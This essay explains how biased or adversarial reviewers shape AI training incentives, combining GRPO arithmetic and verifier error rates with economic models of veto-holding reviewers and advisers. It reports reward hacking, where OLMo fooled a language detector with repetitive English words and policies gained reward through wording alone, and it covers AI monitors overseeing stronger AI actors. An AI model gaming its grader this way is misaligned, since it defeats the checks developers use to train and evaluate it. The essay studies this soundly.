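# Effects of biased or adversarial reviewers on the training incentives of AI models

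## Reviewers, rewards and what effort means for a model in training

In the later stages of training, an AI model writes responses to prompts, a reviewer scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reviewer may be a paid human rater, a program that compares answers with a key, a second language model acting as judge, or a reward model trained on examples of human or AI preferences to score responses. All of these reviewers make mistakes, and many are consistently biased against a format, a length or a way of working, regardless of the quality of the work. Machine learning researchers run training experiments to study how such reviewers affect a model. Economists and political scientists have an older body of theory about agencies, firms and advisers who work under a hostile or partial overseer, and some of it suggests that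 a reviewer biased against the work can get better work out of whoever does it.

If a grader dislikes the style a model nearly always uses, the model might improve the substance of its answers to compensate, drop the style, or learn a trick that satisfies the grader without improving in any other way. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and rigged the automatic checker to reject correct answers containing the code that opens a displayed equation in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics. Models trained with an accurate checker used that code more than any other formatting. Under the rigged checker, the models first stopped using the code and then got better at the sums, eventually scoring about as well as models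 trained with the accurate checker, but later in training. In a harsher version, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo fooled the language detector by putting repetitive English words into its responses.

The style changed and one model learned a trick, but arithmetic was no better with the adversarial reviewer than it would have been under fair marking. This was only one toy task with a mechanical checker, though. Both this result and the effect of another reviewer, which might differ, depend on how scores change a model.

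### From a score to a change in the model

A widely used algorithm for this step is group relative policy optimization, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for training on mathematics. It treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to every possible response. For each question the policy writes a group of *G* responses. Shao and colleagues used groups of 64; Egashira and colleagues used groups of four. The reviewer gives each response a reward *r*, and the algorithm turns the reward into an advantage, which compares the response with the rest of its group:

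$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. To keep the change small, it limits how far one update can move the probabilities and adds a penalty for diverging from a reference model, usually the model from before this stage of training.

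Suppose a fair reviewer marks four responses 8, 6, 4 and 2 out of ten. The mean is 5, so the deviations are 3, 1, −1 and −3. Dividing these by the standard deviation, √5 or about 2.24, gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Although 6 is a mediocre mark, training makes that response more likely because it scored above the group's mean. Training would make the same response less likely if the others in the group had scored 8s and 9s.

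Only score differences within the group affect training. If all four responses had scored 6, or all four had scored 0, every advantage would be zero (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero), and the model would learn nothing from the question. In the simplest version, the reviewer scores only the finished response, and every token (a word or piece of a word) in it receives the same advantage. If a good proof in an odd format scores above the group's average, training therefore reinforces the format along with the proof.

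### Four kinds of skew

Much current training uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic reviewer checks each answer and sets a reward of 1 or 0. The reviewer can reject good work, which is a false negative, or accept bad work, which is a false positive. According to *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), a false negative penalises the policy for behaviour that deserved a reward, and a false positive rewards it for being wrong. The false negative rate is the share of good work rejected, and the false positive rate is the share of bad work accepted. Because these rates have different denominators, even a low false positive rate can let in many wrong answers when a model is still weak. If 20 answers in 100 are right, a reviewer with a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 10% rejects 4 right answers and accepts 8 wrong ones, so a third of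 the 24 answers it accepts are wrong.

The mildest skew is random error. Here the chance of a wrong verdict depends on whether the answer is right or wrong and on nothing else about it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, set out the arithmetic. Write ρ⁺ for the false positive rate and ρ⁻ for the false negative rate. A right answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so the gap between them is

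$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With the rates above, the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7. As long as *J* is positive, a reward with random errors still favours correct answers, as fair marking does. When *J* is zero the reward carries no information about correctness, and when it is negative the reward favours wrong answers. The policy cannot avoid or exploit random errors, because no feature of a response triggers them.

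Severity is a general bias towards low marks, and leniency towards high ones. Their effect depends on the marking scale, as the table shows for the same four responses under different reviewers. Only A and C are in the model's usual style. Each cell gives the reward, then the advantage.

| Reviewer | A (usual style) | B (other style) | C (usual style) | D (other style) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, marks out of ten | 8: +1.34 | 6: +0.45 | 4: −0.45 | 2: −1.34 |
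| Severe, two marks off everything | 6: +1.34 | 4: +0.45 | 2: −0.45 | 0: −1.34 |
| Slanted, four marks off the usual style | 4: +0.45 | 6: +1.34 | 0: −1.34 | 2: −0.45 |
| Pass or fail, threshold 5 | 1: +1.00 | 1: +1.00 | 0: −1.00 | 0: −1.00 |
| Pass or fail, threshold 7 | 1: +1.73 | 0: −0.58 | 0: −0.58 | 0: −0.58 |
| Pass or fail, threshold 5, refuses the usual style | 0: −0.58 | 1: +1.73 | 0: −0.58 | 0: −0.58 |

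On a graded scale, uniform severity does not change the advantages. The two marks each response loses also come off the mean, so they cancel. *PearlVLA* (2026), which applies the same formula to robot control, notes that this holds for any constant offset. The same reviewer must score the whole group for the cancellation to work. If a harsh reviewer marks two of the responses and a mild reviewer marks the other two, the difference between the reviewers affects the advantages.

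Severity does affect training when the reviewer marks work pass or fail, because a more severe reviewer has a higher approval threshold, the lowest quality they accept. Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 makes training discourage B instead of reinforcing it. The model learns nothing from the group if the threshold is 9, where every response fails, or 1, where every response passes.

Gupta and Joshi's survey has examples of reviewers that lean each way. A reward model called AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39.2% of correct responses in one test and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. A language model checking answers to a standard set of mathematics problems accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. These rates alone cannot establish that the first reviewer is severe and the second lenient. If the correct responses that the reward model rejected turned out to share some notation,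 the model would be slanted rather than severe.

Slant is a bias for or against a kind of content, regardless of its quality. In the third row of the table, the reviewer takes four marks off the usual style, and B scores higher than A. Within each style the better response still scores higher than the worse one, so training still rewards quality as well as style. The last row shows the rigged checker from the opening case, which is harsher. It pushes A, the best of the four responses, down exactly as much as the two bad ones. Egashira and colleagues call such errors systematic. The policy can learn to avoid or trigger them, so the error rates change during training. Their checker for English began with a false negative rate close to 1, which fell quickly once the model stopped producing text that the detector classified as English.

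A reward can be slanted without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a slant the company introduced by accident while training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward signal for that personality tended to score responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other responses to the same problem. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their mentions of "goblin". The habit also spread to responses without the personality, where that signal had never applied. This slant favoured something the model had seldom done. A slant against the model's default tendency, meaning what it does most often before the training in question, affects more responses from the start, because most of what the model writes shows that tendency.

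An adversarial reviewer is instructed or rewarded to find fault. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a setup in which one model solves problems, another audits the solutions, and both adapt to rewards set by whoever oversees the training. A policy needs to learn its way around a fixed bias only once, whereas an auditor in training can change as the solver changes. An auditor rewarded only for finding real faults opposes the solver but may still judge its work accurately.

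### Slack and drift

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when a principal delegates work to an agent whose interests differ from the principal's and whose work the principal can only partly observe. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, distinguish two ways this can go wrong in American government agencies, whose regulations a court or a presidential review office can block. Slack means the agency pursues its mandate with too little effort, diverting resources to other things, such as leisure for its staff. Drift means it works towards the wrong aim, as when an industry captures the agency that regulates it. Other writers say "shirking" for slack, or use "drift" for both.

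Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson do not discuss AI, so applying their terms to a model in training is an extrapolation. The developer is the principal and the model is the agent. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* makes the first part of this comparison explicit, with a principal that cares about the behaviour rewards produce and not about the rewards themselves. A lenient pass-or-fail reviewer produces something like slack, because the model stops improving once every response passes, even if the work is still far from good. A slanted reviewer produces something like drift. But an agency drifts because of its own aims or its captors', whereas a model can drift because of the developer's own reviewer, as when the reward signal produced the goblins.

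### What effort can mean for a model

Slack is a shortage of effort, and it is not obvious what a language model would be short of. The most literal candidate is computation spent on a task. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model an agent that runs a language model and privately chooses how many tokens, *x*, to spend. Quality rises quickly at first and levels off at a ceiling *M*:

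$$q(x) = M\,(1 - e^{-kx})$$

where *k* sets how fast it levels off. The agent receives a share α of the quality it delivers and pays *c* per token. It stops where one more token costs as much as it brings in:

$$x^* = \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\frac{\alpha M k}{c}$$

If α is no greater than *c*/(*Mk*), the agent uses no tokens. In an invented example with a ceiling of 80% accuracy, *k* = 0.001 and *c* = 0.02, an agent with a share of one half uses 693 tokens and reaches 40% accuracy, while one that receives the full value uses twice as many tokens and reaches 60%. Each token of thinking reduces this agent's net benefit. That is true of a model in training only if the developer builds a length penalty into the reward, so the model may have no economic reason to slack.

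The other two candidates concern learning. A training run has a limited number of updates, and while the rigged checker was training the models to stop using a format, their arithmetic lagged behind that of accurately marked models. Learning can also improve either real quality or only the appearance of it. Egashira and colleagues distinguished these by tracking two scores, the reward from the flawed checker and the reward an accurate one would have given. Real improvement raises both scores, while a trick raises only the first.

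Accurate checkers are rarely available outside toy tasks, but there are cruder tests. In one experiment from Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers trained a policy against a reward model that scored each step of its reasoning. When they rephrased the responses, 43% of the gain in reward vanished, which means that much of the learning had gone into wording. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) applies a similar idea to people facing an automated decision, such as a school admission that depends on age, household income, area code and an earlier report card. It separates the features an applicant can game from those whose change is a real improvement, holds the first group fixed, and checks whether the applicant now deserves a different decision.

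A trained model's effort is best defined as the share of its learning and computation that goes into improving its work rather than making the work look good. Token count alone is not an adequate measure, because a reviewer that prefers long answers can get longer ones with no more thought in them.

### Foresight and reinforcement

The agent in an economic model knows that a review is coming. It estimates what the overseer will accept, weighs that against the effort required, and chooses before the overseer has seen anything. In the training loop, the model produces a response, the response is scored, and the score is then used to change the model's parameters. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* argues that the usual comparison with a dog that learns to sit for biscuits is misleading, because the model never receives the biscuit. A closer comparison is a breeder who asks a hundred dogs to sit and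 breeds from the ones that do. Reward selects among behaviours, and the model doesn't have to want it. An earlier essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, says that reward chisels "cognitive grooves into an agent". Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly describes reinforcement learning as a process that strengthens or weakens patterns of thought according to the behaviour they caused.

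*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, records the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. An algorithm that searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward does aim at reward. Group relative policy optimization does no such search, and Shao and colleagues even dropped the separate model that older methods train to predict future reward. The selection account therefore looks right as a description of the training loop discussed here. Training could still produce a model that predicts its grader's judgments and acts on the prediction, and some models do this.

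The difference matters when a grader dislikes a style. An economic agent that heard of the dislike could switch at once to a style it had never tried. A policy that always used the disliked style would fail every time under a checker that rejects it, so its advantage would always be zero and it would not change. It needs to produce occasional responses in another style that the reviewer can reinforce. Egashira and colleagues' models could move away from English because the false negative rate began close to 1 and not at 1. A policy can also reach, without any calculation, the behaviour that a calculating agent would have chosen. OLMo did not have to know that a language detector existed in order to fool it. A threat of rejection has no effect on the parameters if no actual response is ever rejected. An economic model of a hostile reviewer can therefore at most suggest where training will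 settle, and only if the policy samples the better behaviour often enough to get there.

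## How an opposed reviewer with a veto raises effort, and when the agent gives up

A hostile reviewer gives an agent a reason to work harder and also a reason not to try. In *Political Agency, Oversight, and Bias*, Turner (2019) worked out when each reason is stronger. The model has an agent who makes policy, a reviewer who can block it, and a principal who appoints the agent and is affected by the result.

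### The moves and the payoffs

The strictness of a pollution rule can be represented as a point on a line. The principal's ideal point is 0, the agent's is *t*<sub>A</sub> and the reviewer's is *t*<sub>R</sub>. An agent at 0.3 wants a slightly stricter rule than the principal does, and a reviewer at −1 wants a much laxer one. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and its ideal point, so one large miss is worse than several small ones that add up to the same distance.

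The agent moves first and chooses how much effort *e* to make, for example by hiring engineers or collecting data. It then writes a rule aimed at its own ideal point, *t*<sub>A</sub>. The rule's outcome varies randomly around that point with variance *V*(*e*), which falls as effort rises. The reviewer sees the agent's effort and either approves or rejects the rule. If the reviewer rejects it, the outcome varies around 0 with variance *V*<sub>F</sub>, because nobody has fitted the policy to the facts. Each unit of effort reduces the agent's payoff by *c* whatever the verdict, and a rejection reduces it by a further π.

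On average, a squared distance equals the squared bias plus the variance. With λ for the weight the agent puts on outcomes, the expected payoffs are:

| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | −*t*<sub>A</sub>² − *V*(*e*) | −*V*<sub>F</sub> |
| Agent | −λ*V*(*e*) − *ce* | −λ(*t*<sub>A</sub>² + *V*<sub>F</sub>) − *ce* − π |
| Reviewer | −(*t*<sub>A</sub> − *t*<sub>R</sub>)² − *V*(*e*) | −*t*<sub>R</sub>² − *V*<sub>F</sub> |

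The reviewer approves if approval leaves it at least as well off as rejection. Multiply out the square in the bottom row, and *t*<sub>R</sub>² cancels, which leaves

$$V_F - V(e) \;\ge\; t_A^2 - 2\,t_A t_R$$

The left side is the precision that the agent's work adds, and the right side is the reviewer's loss from the agent's bias. When the agent and reviewer are biased in the same direction, the last term reduces that loss, and a reviewer with a strong enough bias will approve even an imprecise rule. When their biases are opposed, the term increases the loss, so the reviewer approves only a rule precise enough to make up for it.

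### Deference, conditional approval and certain rejection

If the condition holds even at zero effort, the reviewer approves everything. Under this deference, the agent works as hard as it would with no review, stopping when the added precision is no longer worth another unit of effort to it. If the condition fails at zero effort but holds at some higher effort, approval requires a minimum effort *ē*. If it fails even at the best precision the agent can reach, the reviewer always rejects and any effort is wasted.

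Only conditional approval can raise effort, and it doesn't always do so. An agent that would have done more than *ē* anyway can ignore the review. An agent that would have done less has to choose between working up to *ē* and doing nothing. It complies if

$$\lambda V(\bar e) + c\,\bar e \;\le\; \lambda\,(t_A^2 + V_F) + \pi$$

The right side is the agent's total loss from a rejection: the outcome moves away from the agent's ideal point and becomes less predictable, and the agent incurs the penalty.

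A later model, in *Reviewing Procedure versus Judging Substance* (Turner, 2022), has the same regimes but only two levels of effort. With a deferential reviewer, the agent chooses high effort if the gain in precision is worth the effort. Under conditional approval, the agent has two more reasons to choose it, which are to avoid the penalty for rejection and the harm from a stock policy that ignores circumstances. The veto makes effort more attractive because effort now protects the agent's policy from rejection as well as improving it.

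### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show the mechanism and are not Turner's. Let *V*<sub>F</sub> = 1 and *V*(*e*) = 0.1 + 0.9(1 − *e*)², so variance falls from 1 at no effort to 0.1 at full effort. The agent's ideal point is 0.3, and it puts a weight of 1 on outcomes. Each unit of effort lowers its payoff by 1.6, and having its work rejected lowers it by 0.1. The reviewer then approves whenever *V*(*e*) is at most 0.91 + 0.6*t*<sub>R</sub>.

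| Reviewer's ideal point | Effort needed for approval | Agent's effort | Verdict | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.11 | approval | −0.90 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | approval | −0.70 |
| −1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | approval | −0.40 |
| −1.2 | 0.68 | 0 | rejection | −1.00 |
| −1.5 | out of reach | 0 | rejection | −1.00 |

Without review, the agent would choose an effort of 0.11. That already satisfies the neutral reviewer in the top row, so the review changes nothing. As the reviewer's preferences move further from the agent's, the required effort rises, and the agent raises its effort to match, up to 0.52. At that level, complying gives the agent −1.14, only slightly better than the −1.19 it would get by doing nothing and accepting rejection.

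With the reviewer at −1.2, the agent could still meet the threshold with an effort of 0.68, but complying would give it a payoff of −1.28, so it is better off giving up. A reviewer at −1.5 requires a variance of at most 0.01, and the agent can't get below 0.1 at any level of effort.

The best reviewer for this principal is at about −1.09, where the agent's effort reaches 0.58 and the principal gets −0.35. If the reviewer is slightly further out, the principal's payoff drops to −1. A principal who isn't sure of the agent's effort cost should therefore choose a reviewer well short of that point. If effort cost 1.8 per unit instead of 1.6, the agent in the third row would give up too. A harsher penalty for rejection moves the point outwards, but it can't make an unreachable threshold reachable. Doubling the penalty to 0.2 would be just enough to make the agent in the fourth row comply, and the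 principal would get −0.28.

### Why the principal gains, and what becomes of the ally principle

It may look odd that the principal should profit from a reviewer who shares none of its aims. The algebra is short. When the veto raises effort, the agent does just enough to leave the reviewer indifferent, so *V*(*e*) equals *V*<sub>F</sub> − *t*<sub>A</sub>² + 2*t*<sub>A</sub>*t*<sub>R</sub>. Put that into the principal's payoff and the agent's squared bias cancels:

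$$-t_A^2 - V(e) = -V_F - 2\,t_A t_R$$

If the two biases have opposite signs, the principal's payoff is higher than under a rejection, and the difference is twice the product of the biases' sizes. In the third row, the difference is 2 × 0.3 × 1, or 0.6. The reviewer dislikes the agent's slant more than the principal does, so it demands more precision as compensation than the principal would have accepted. Precision benefits everyone, so the principal gains from this demand without having to make it.

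When the principal does the reviewing instead, *t*<sub>R</sub> = 0 and the product is zero. The agent knows that the principal would approve anything slightly better than no policy work at all. Turner therefore finds that competing biases in the agent and reviewer produce better outcomes than the principal could get by monitoring the agent directly.

The ally principle is the claim that a principal does best with an agent whose preferences are closest to its own. It belongs to the literature on delegation that Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, re-examined, and it sounds like common sense. But keep the reviewer in the example at −1 and let the principal choose the agent:

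| Agent's ideal point | Agent's effort | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.11 | −0.90 |
| 0 (a perfect ally) | 0.11 | −0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | −0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | −0.40 |
| 0.35 | 0 | −1.00 |

The agent with no slant, the principal's perfect ally, is a mediocre choice. It puts in little effort because the reviewer has no slant to object to and approves whatever it does. The agent with a slant of −0.3 is an even worse choice, because the reviewer likes that slant and the principal doesn't. The agent with a slant of 0.3 has to put in effort to get the reviewer's approval.

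According to Turner's abstract, the principal benefits from an agent biased against the reviewer when oversight improves the agent's incentives to invest. Otherwise, the bias only hurts the principal. An agent with a bias of 0.05 is not biased enough to provoke a demanding review, and the principal gets slightly less from it than from the ally. The ally is also best when the reviewer approves everything, while the choice of agent doesn't affect the outcome when the reviewer rejects everything.

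Other models contradict the related idea that a principal should give a better-aligned agent more discretion. In *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022), the set of choices the principal allows does not consistently grow or shrink as alignment increases. When preferences are close enough, the principal allows only one choice. So the ally principle does not always hold, and Turner's exception to it has an unusually simple cause.

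### When the agent can trade slant for quality

Turner's agent never softens its slant, because the reviewer responds only to effort. In *Veto Players and Policy Development*, Hirsch and Shotts (2025) let the agent make concessions on both slant and effort. Their agents are policy developers, such as the two parties in the US Senate. A developer drafts a proposal with an ideology *y* and a quality *q*. A person with ideal point *x* gets *q* − (*x* − *y*)² from it, so everyone values quality equally. Producing each unit of quality subtracts α from the developer's payoff, with α above 2, so nobody produces it for its own sake. A centrist decisionmaker at 0, who corresponds to the principal, picks a proposal. Two veto players, one on either side of the decisionmaker, can each block it, which leaves the existing policy in place.

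Start with one developer on the right, at *x*<sub>D</sub>, whose proposal has to get past a veto player on the left, at *x*<sub>V</sub>. If the developer proposes anything, it chooses

$$y = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,x_D + \left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right)x_V$$

and adds just enough quality to win the veto player over. The more expensive quality is, the more of its own ideology the developer gives up instead. It proposes nothing if the existing policy already lies closer to its ideal point than this compromise does.

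An example with invented numbers shows how much the veto player's position matters. Suppose the developer is at 1, the existing policy is at −0.4, and each unit of quality takes 3 units of effort.

| Veto player | Ideology proposed | Quality | Decisionmaker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 |
| at −0.5 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| at −1 | −0.33 | 0.08 | −0.03 |

With no veto player, the developer supplies only enough quality to make up for its proposal's slant, and the decisionmaker is no better off than with a basic policy at its own ideal point. A somewhat hostile veto player gets a better and more moderate proposal. A very hostile one gets a proposal so close to its own preference that it needs little quality to be accepted, and the decisionmaker is worse off than with no veto player. If the existing policy were at −0.2 instead, the developer would make no proposal to the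 veto player at −1.

Most of the paper concerns two developers on opposite sides, where vetoes have less of an advantage because competition alone already raises quality. With developers at −1 and 1 and the same costs, Hirsch and Shotts's formula gives the decisionmaker 0.14 from free competition. The veto player at −0.5, with a mirror image at 0.5, still beats that, because the right-hand developer's proposal is good enough that its rival doesn't find it worthwhile to compete. So the centrist decisionmaker does best when only one side is drafting proposals, which an observer might take as a sign that something had gone wrong.

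Hirsch and Shotts find that vetoes do harm in three kinds of case. Moderate veto players who protect a moderate existing policy weaken competition because they limit both what a developer can win and what it can lose by staying out. More extreme veto players end development altogether when the existing policy is moderate. In some intermediate cases, one developer gets a proposal through, but it is worse than what free competition would have produced. Once quality costs more than about 3.68 per unit, very extreme veto players hurt the decisionmaker wherever the existing policy lies. Hirsch and Shotts proved some of these results and found others by computing many cases.

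They apply the model to the filibuster, the Senate rule that in effect requires 60 votes out of 100 for major laws. Under this rule, the 41st and 60th most liberal senators hold the vetoes, and since the 1970s their positions have moved apart faster than those of the middle members of the two parties. Over the same period, the Senate went from both parties drafting laws, to the majority drafting and the minority obstructing, and then to gridlock. This sequence fits the model, but it covers one institution over one period, and much else changed in American politics at the same time.

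*Veto Players and Policy Entrepreneurship* (Hirsch and Shotts, 2015), an earlier version of the work, shows that the decisionmaker can benefit from a veto player only if the veto player's ideology counterbalances a developer's. This condition matches Turner's. The paper also explains why many older models recommend protecting experts from hostile oversight. In those models, an expert's effort produces general information that a hostile overseer can use for its own ends, so the expert stops gathering it. In this paper's model, the quality is tied to the proposal, so anyone who wants the quality has to accept the proposal.

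### A reviewer that sees the work instead of the effort

None of these models of policymaking is about AI, so what follows about graders in training is extrapolation, except where a source discusses AI. The extrapolation depends on three features of Turner's reviewer: it sees effort, it can only accept or reject, and it can't commit in advance to being stricter than it will want to be when it decides.

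During training, graders seldom see effort, if effort means the share of learning and computation that goes into better work. They see a response, or sometimes just a final answer. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson study a reviewer who sees some kinds of effort and not others. Turner (2022) studies what changes when a biased reviewer also judges the content. In the model, circumstances call for an action of 0, 1 or some larger number. The agent knows which action is called for and wants to take it, while the reviewer always wants a somewhat lower one. If the reviewer rejects the agent's action, it is replaced with 0.

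If the reviewer looks only at effort, the agent always does what the circumstances call for, because the verdict doesn't depend on the action. When the reviewer also looks at the action, Turner finds that the agent stays honest only if the two roughly agree. Suppose the possible actions are 0, 1 and 3, effort is low, and the reviewer wants one unit less than the circumstances call for. When 3 is right, the reviewer would like 2, but it prefers 3 to 0 and approves. When 1 is right, the reviewer would like 0, so it rejects 1. The agent therefore does 0 instead, to avoid rejection, and its knowledge of the circumstances goes unused. If the reviewer is even more biased, the agent always does 0.

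The agent may also exaggerate. Suppose the largest possible action is 1.5 and the reviewer wants 0.6 less than the correct action. The reviewer will reject a 1 but approve a 1.5, so the agent does 1.5 when 1 would have been correct. This works as long as 1.5 is correct in at least 70% of the cases that call for some action, since otherwise the reviewer would stop believing the agent. Effort still helps a little, because a reviewer whose goals are further from the agent's will accept an honest action if the agent carries it out precisely. But Turner concludes that a reviewer can sometimes do better by not looking at the content. Patty and Turner also find, in *Ex Post Review and Expert Policymaking*, that an expert's behaviour under accept-or-reject review depends on how far the two sides' goals differ, how much is at stake and how uncertain the right choice is.

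Training looks much more like this second arrangement. The grader reads the response, and the policy can change the parts the grader dislikes. Egashira and colleagues' models could satisfy their rigged checker by dropping a piece of LaTeX code, but the checker would have rejected any response that kept it, however good the math was.

A grader closer to the 2019 model would let quality make up for style. Suppose a judge takes four marks out of ten off any response in the model's usual style, then passes any response that still has at least five. A response in the usual style must be worth nine to pass, while one in another style needs only five. Turner's agent would have to produce a response worth nine. A language model can switch styles instead, and if it samples responses in another style at all, it will probably find one worth five much sooner than it learns to write nines. An opposed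 grader is therefore most likely to raise quality where the policy can't easily drop what the grader dislikes, such as a method of proof for which it has no substitute.

### A veto or a reward

Turner's reviewer can refuse the agent's work but can't tell the agent what to do instead. This restriction protects the principal. If a reviewer at −1 could move the outcome to its own ideal point, the principal would lose 1 from bias alone, as much as with no agent, before counting any imprecision.

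Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study this difference for AI. A strong AI system acts, and a weaker one monitors it. Either may be biased. The monitor learns the actor's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning, but the human doesn't. The human can give the monitor one of three powers: to approve the actor or fall back on a fixed safe action, to choose which actions the actor may take, or to set the actor's rewards.

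A monitor that sets rewards will replace the actor's bias with its own bias, *w*, so the human loses *w*² regardless of the actor's bias. A monitor with only a veto passes on less of its own bias and corrects less of the actor's. In one of the paper's examples, the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the actor's is either 0 or 0.3. The paper's loss formulas imply that the human should grant only the veto if the actor is biased less than about 9% of the time, and the power over rewards if it is biased more than about 12% of the time. Between those figures, the power to restrict actions is best.

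The actor in this example doesn't choose how much effort to make, so an opposed monitor can't get it to do better work, and the monitor's bias can only do harm. The example is therefore a poor test of Turner's result, but it usefully shows the harm a biased reviewer can do when it has more than a veto.

A reward model that gives graded scores has something closer to the power over rewards than to a veto, and so does a rater who must pick the better of two responses. An automatic checker that marks answers right or wrong does have a veto over any single answer. But each rejection is also a reward of 0, so over a whole training run, a checker that keeps rejecting the same content moves the policy towards whatever it accepts. In Turner's model, by contrast, a veto leaves the agent's aims unchanged.

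In the economic models, a rejection also means somebody has to live with the fallback, and fear of it partly motivates the agent. A rejected training response has no such consequence. A policy trained only on passes and failures also gets no reward for quality beyond the threshold, whereas Turner's agent cares somewhat about precision for its own sake. And unless the developer penalizes computation, extra effort doesn't reduce the policy's reward. The agent in the fourth row of the worked example gave up because complying took too much effort, but a policy in the same position would more likely stall because none of its attempts passed.

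### Commitment to a strict threshold

In Turner's model, the principal can't make a stricter standard credible just by announcing it, because the agent has already done the work by the time the principal reviews it. In the worked example, a neutral principal could threaten to reject any effort below 0.58. But if the effort were 0.11, the principal would get −0.90 from approving and −1 from rejecting, so it would approve. The agent foresees this and ignores the threat. A reviewer at −1.09 makes the same threat credible because it actually prefers to reject.

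Much of an opposed reviewer's value comes from the neutral principal's inability to commit to a threshold. If the principal could commit, it would get effort of 0.58 and a payoff of −0.35 without an opposed reviewer, the same as with the best one. It would also have almost no reason to prefer a biased agent. With a binding threshold set as high as each agent will tolerate, the principal gets −0.36 with a perfect ally and −0.35 with the agent at 0.3. The ally principle therefore fails in this example mostly because the principal can't commit.

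Developers can mostly commit to a standard in advance. They write the checker or the judge's instructions before training starts, and the program applies the same threshold to every response. Rejecting a good answer has no downside for the checker, so it has no incentive to become lenient. Bergemann and colleagues explicitly assume that the designer can commit to rewards in advance. In their scheme, the human writes a menu of reward schedules, each of which cancels one possible bias in the actor, and lets the monitor choose one. Every schedule also includes two extreme actions with carefully set rewards. If the monitor picks the schedule that fits the actor's real bias, the actor never wants to take either extreme action. If the monitor picks a different schedule to move the actor toward its own preference, the actor will take an extreme action in some circumstances, which hurts the monitor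 more than it gains from the shift. The monitor therefore chooses honestly, and the human gets its ideal action while knowing only an upper limit on the monitor's bias.

That construction needs a monitor that knows the actor's bias exactly and an actor that responds precisely to its rewards, and nobody has either. Without them, a developer who wants a higher standard can still raise the approval threshold, and doesn't need a reviewer who dislikes the model's habits to enforce it. An opposed reviewer is more useful when someone judges each piece of work afresh and loses something by refusing it, like an engineer who needs a patch today and will take a mediocre one over none.

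## Disagreement as a reason to gather evidence, and to withhold it

Turner's reviewer gets more effort out of an agent because the two want different outcomes. Disagreement about the facts can have a similar effect, even between people who want the same outcome. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser (the agent) who gathers evidence for a decision maker (both principal and reviewer). The two would make the same choice if they knew the truth, but they start with different beliefs about it.

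### Two reasons to look for evidence

The truth is a number ω. The decision maker chooses a number *a*, and the decision maker and the adviser each lose (*a* − ω)². Both are uncertain about ω with variance σ₀², but the decision maker's best guess is 0 and the adviser's is μ. The adviser chooses the probability *p* of finding a signal, which is a noisy measurement of ω. A higher probability takes more effort. The adviser can't forge a signal but can hide one and claim to have found nothing.

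After seeing a signal, each person moves to a weighted average of the signal and their own first guess, with weight ρ on the signal. Their disagreement therefore shrinks from μ to (1 − ρ)μ. If the adviser had to publish every signal, the expected gain from finding one would be

$$(\sigma_0^2 - \tilde\sigma^2) \;+\; \left(\mu^2 - (1-\rho)^2\mu^2\right)$$

where σ̃² is the variance that remains afterwards. The first bracket is the value of knowing more, which is the same for every adviser. The second is the persuasion motive. The adviser thinks the decision maker is wrong by μ and expects evidence to correct part of the error. The decision maker, oddly enough, expects the same evidence to bring the adviser round. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, proved a general version of this: roughly, each side expects a more informative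 experiment to move the other's belief towards its own starting point.

The adviser's other motive for gathering evidence appears when the adviser can hide signals. An adviser with a high first guess will hide some low signals, and the decision maker knows this. Silence therefore lowers the decision maker's choice from 0 to some negative number *a*<sub>∅</sub>, which is further from what the adviser wants. Avoiding that drop adds *a*<sub>∅</sub>² − 2*a*<sub>∅</sub>μ to the gain from finding a signal, which is positive because *a*<sub>∅</sub> and μ have opposite signs.

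### Two beliefs and one trial

An invented example with only two possible truths shows both motives. A manager must decide what share of a budget to put into a new technology. The right share is 1 if the technology works and 0 if it doesn't. The manager and adviser each lose the square of the error. The manager thinks there is a 20% chance that the technology works, and the adviser thinks 80%. A trial would give the right result 80% of the time. The effort needed to complete it with probability *p* adds 0.3*p*² to the adviser's loss.

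A positive result would raise the manager's belief from 20% to 50%, so the adviser reports it. A negative result would lower the adviser's own belief to 50% and the manager's to 6%. The adviser would then want the manager to invest half the budget, but the manager would invest only 6% after seeing the result, so the adviser withholds it. The manager anticipates this, treats silence as mildly bad news, and invests 14%.

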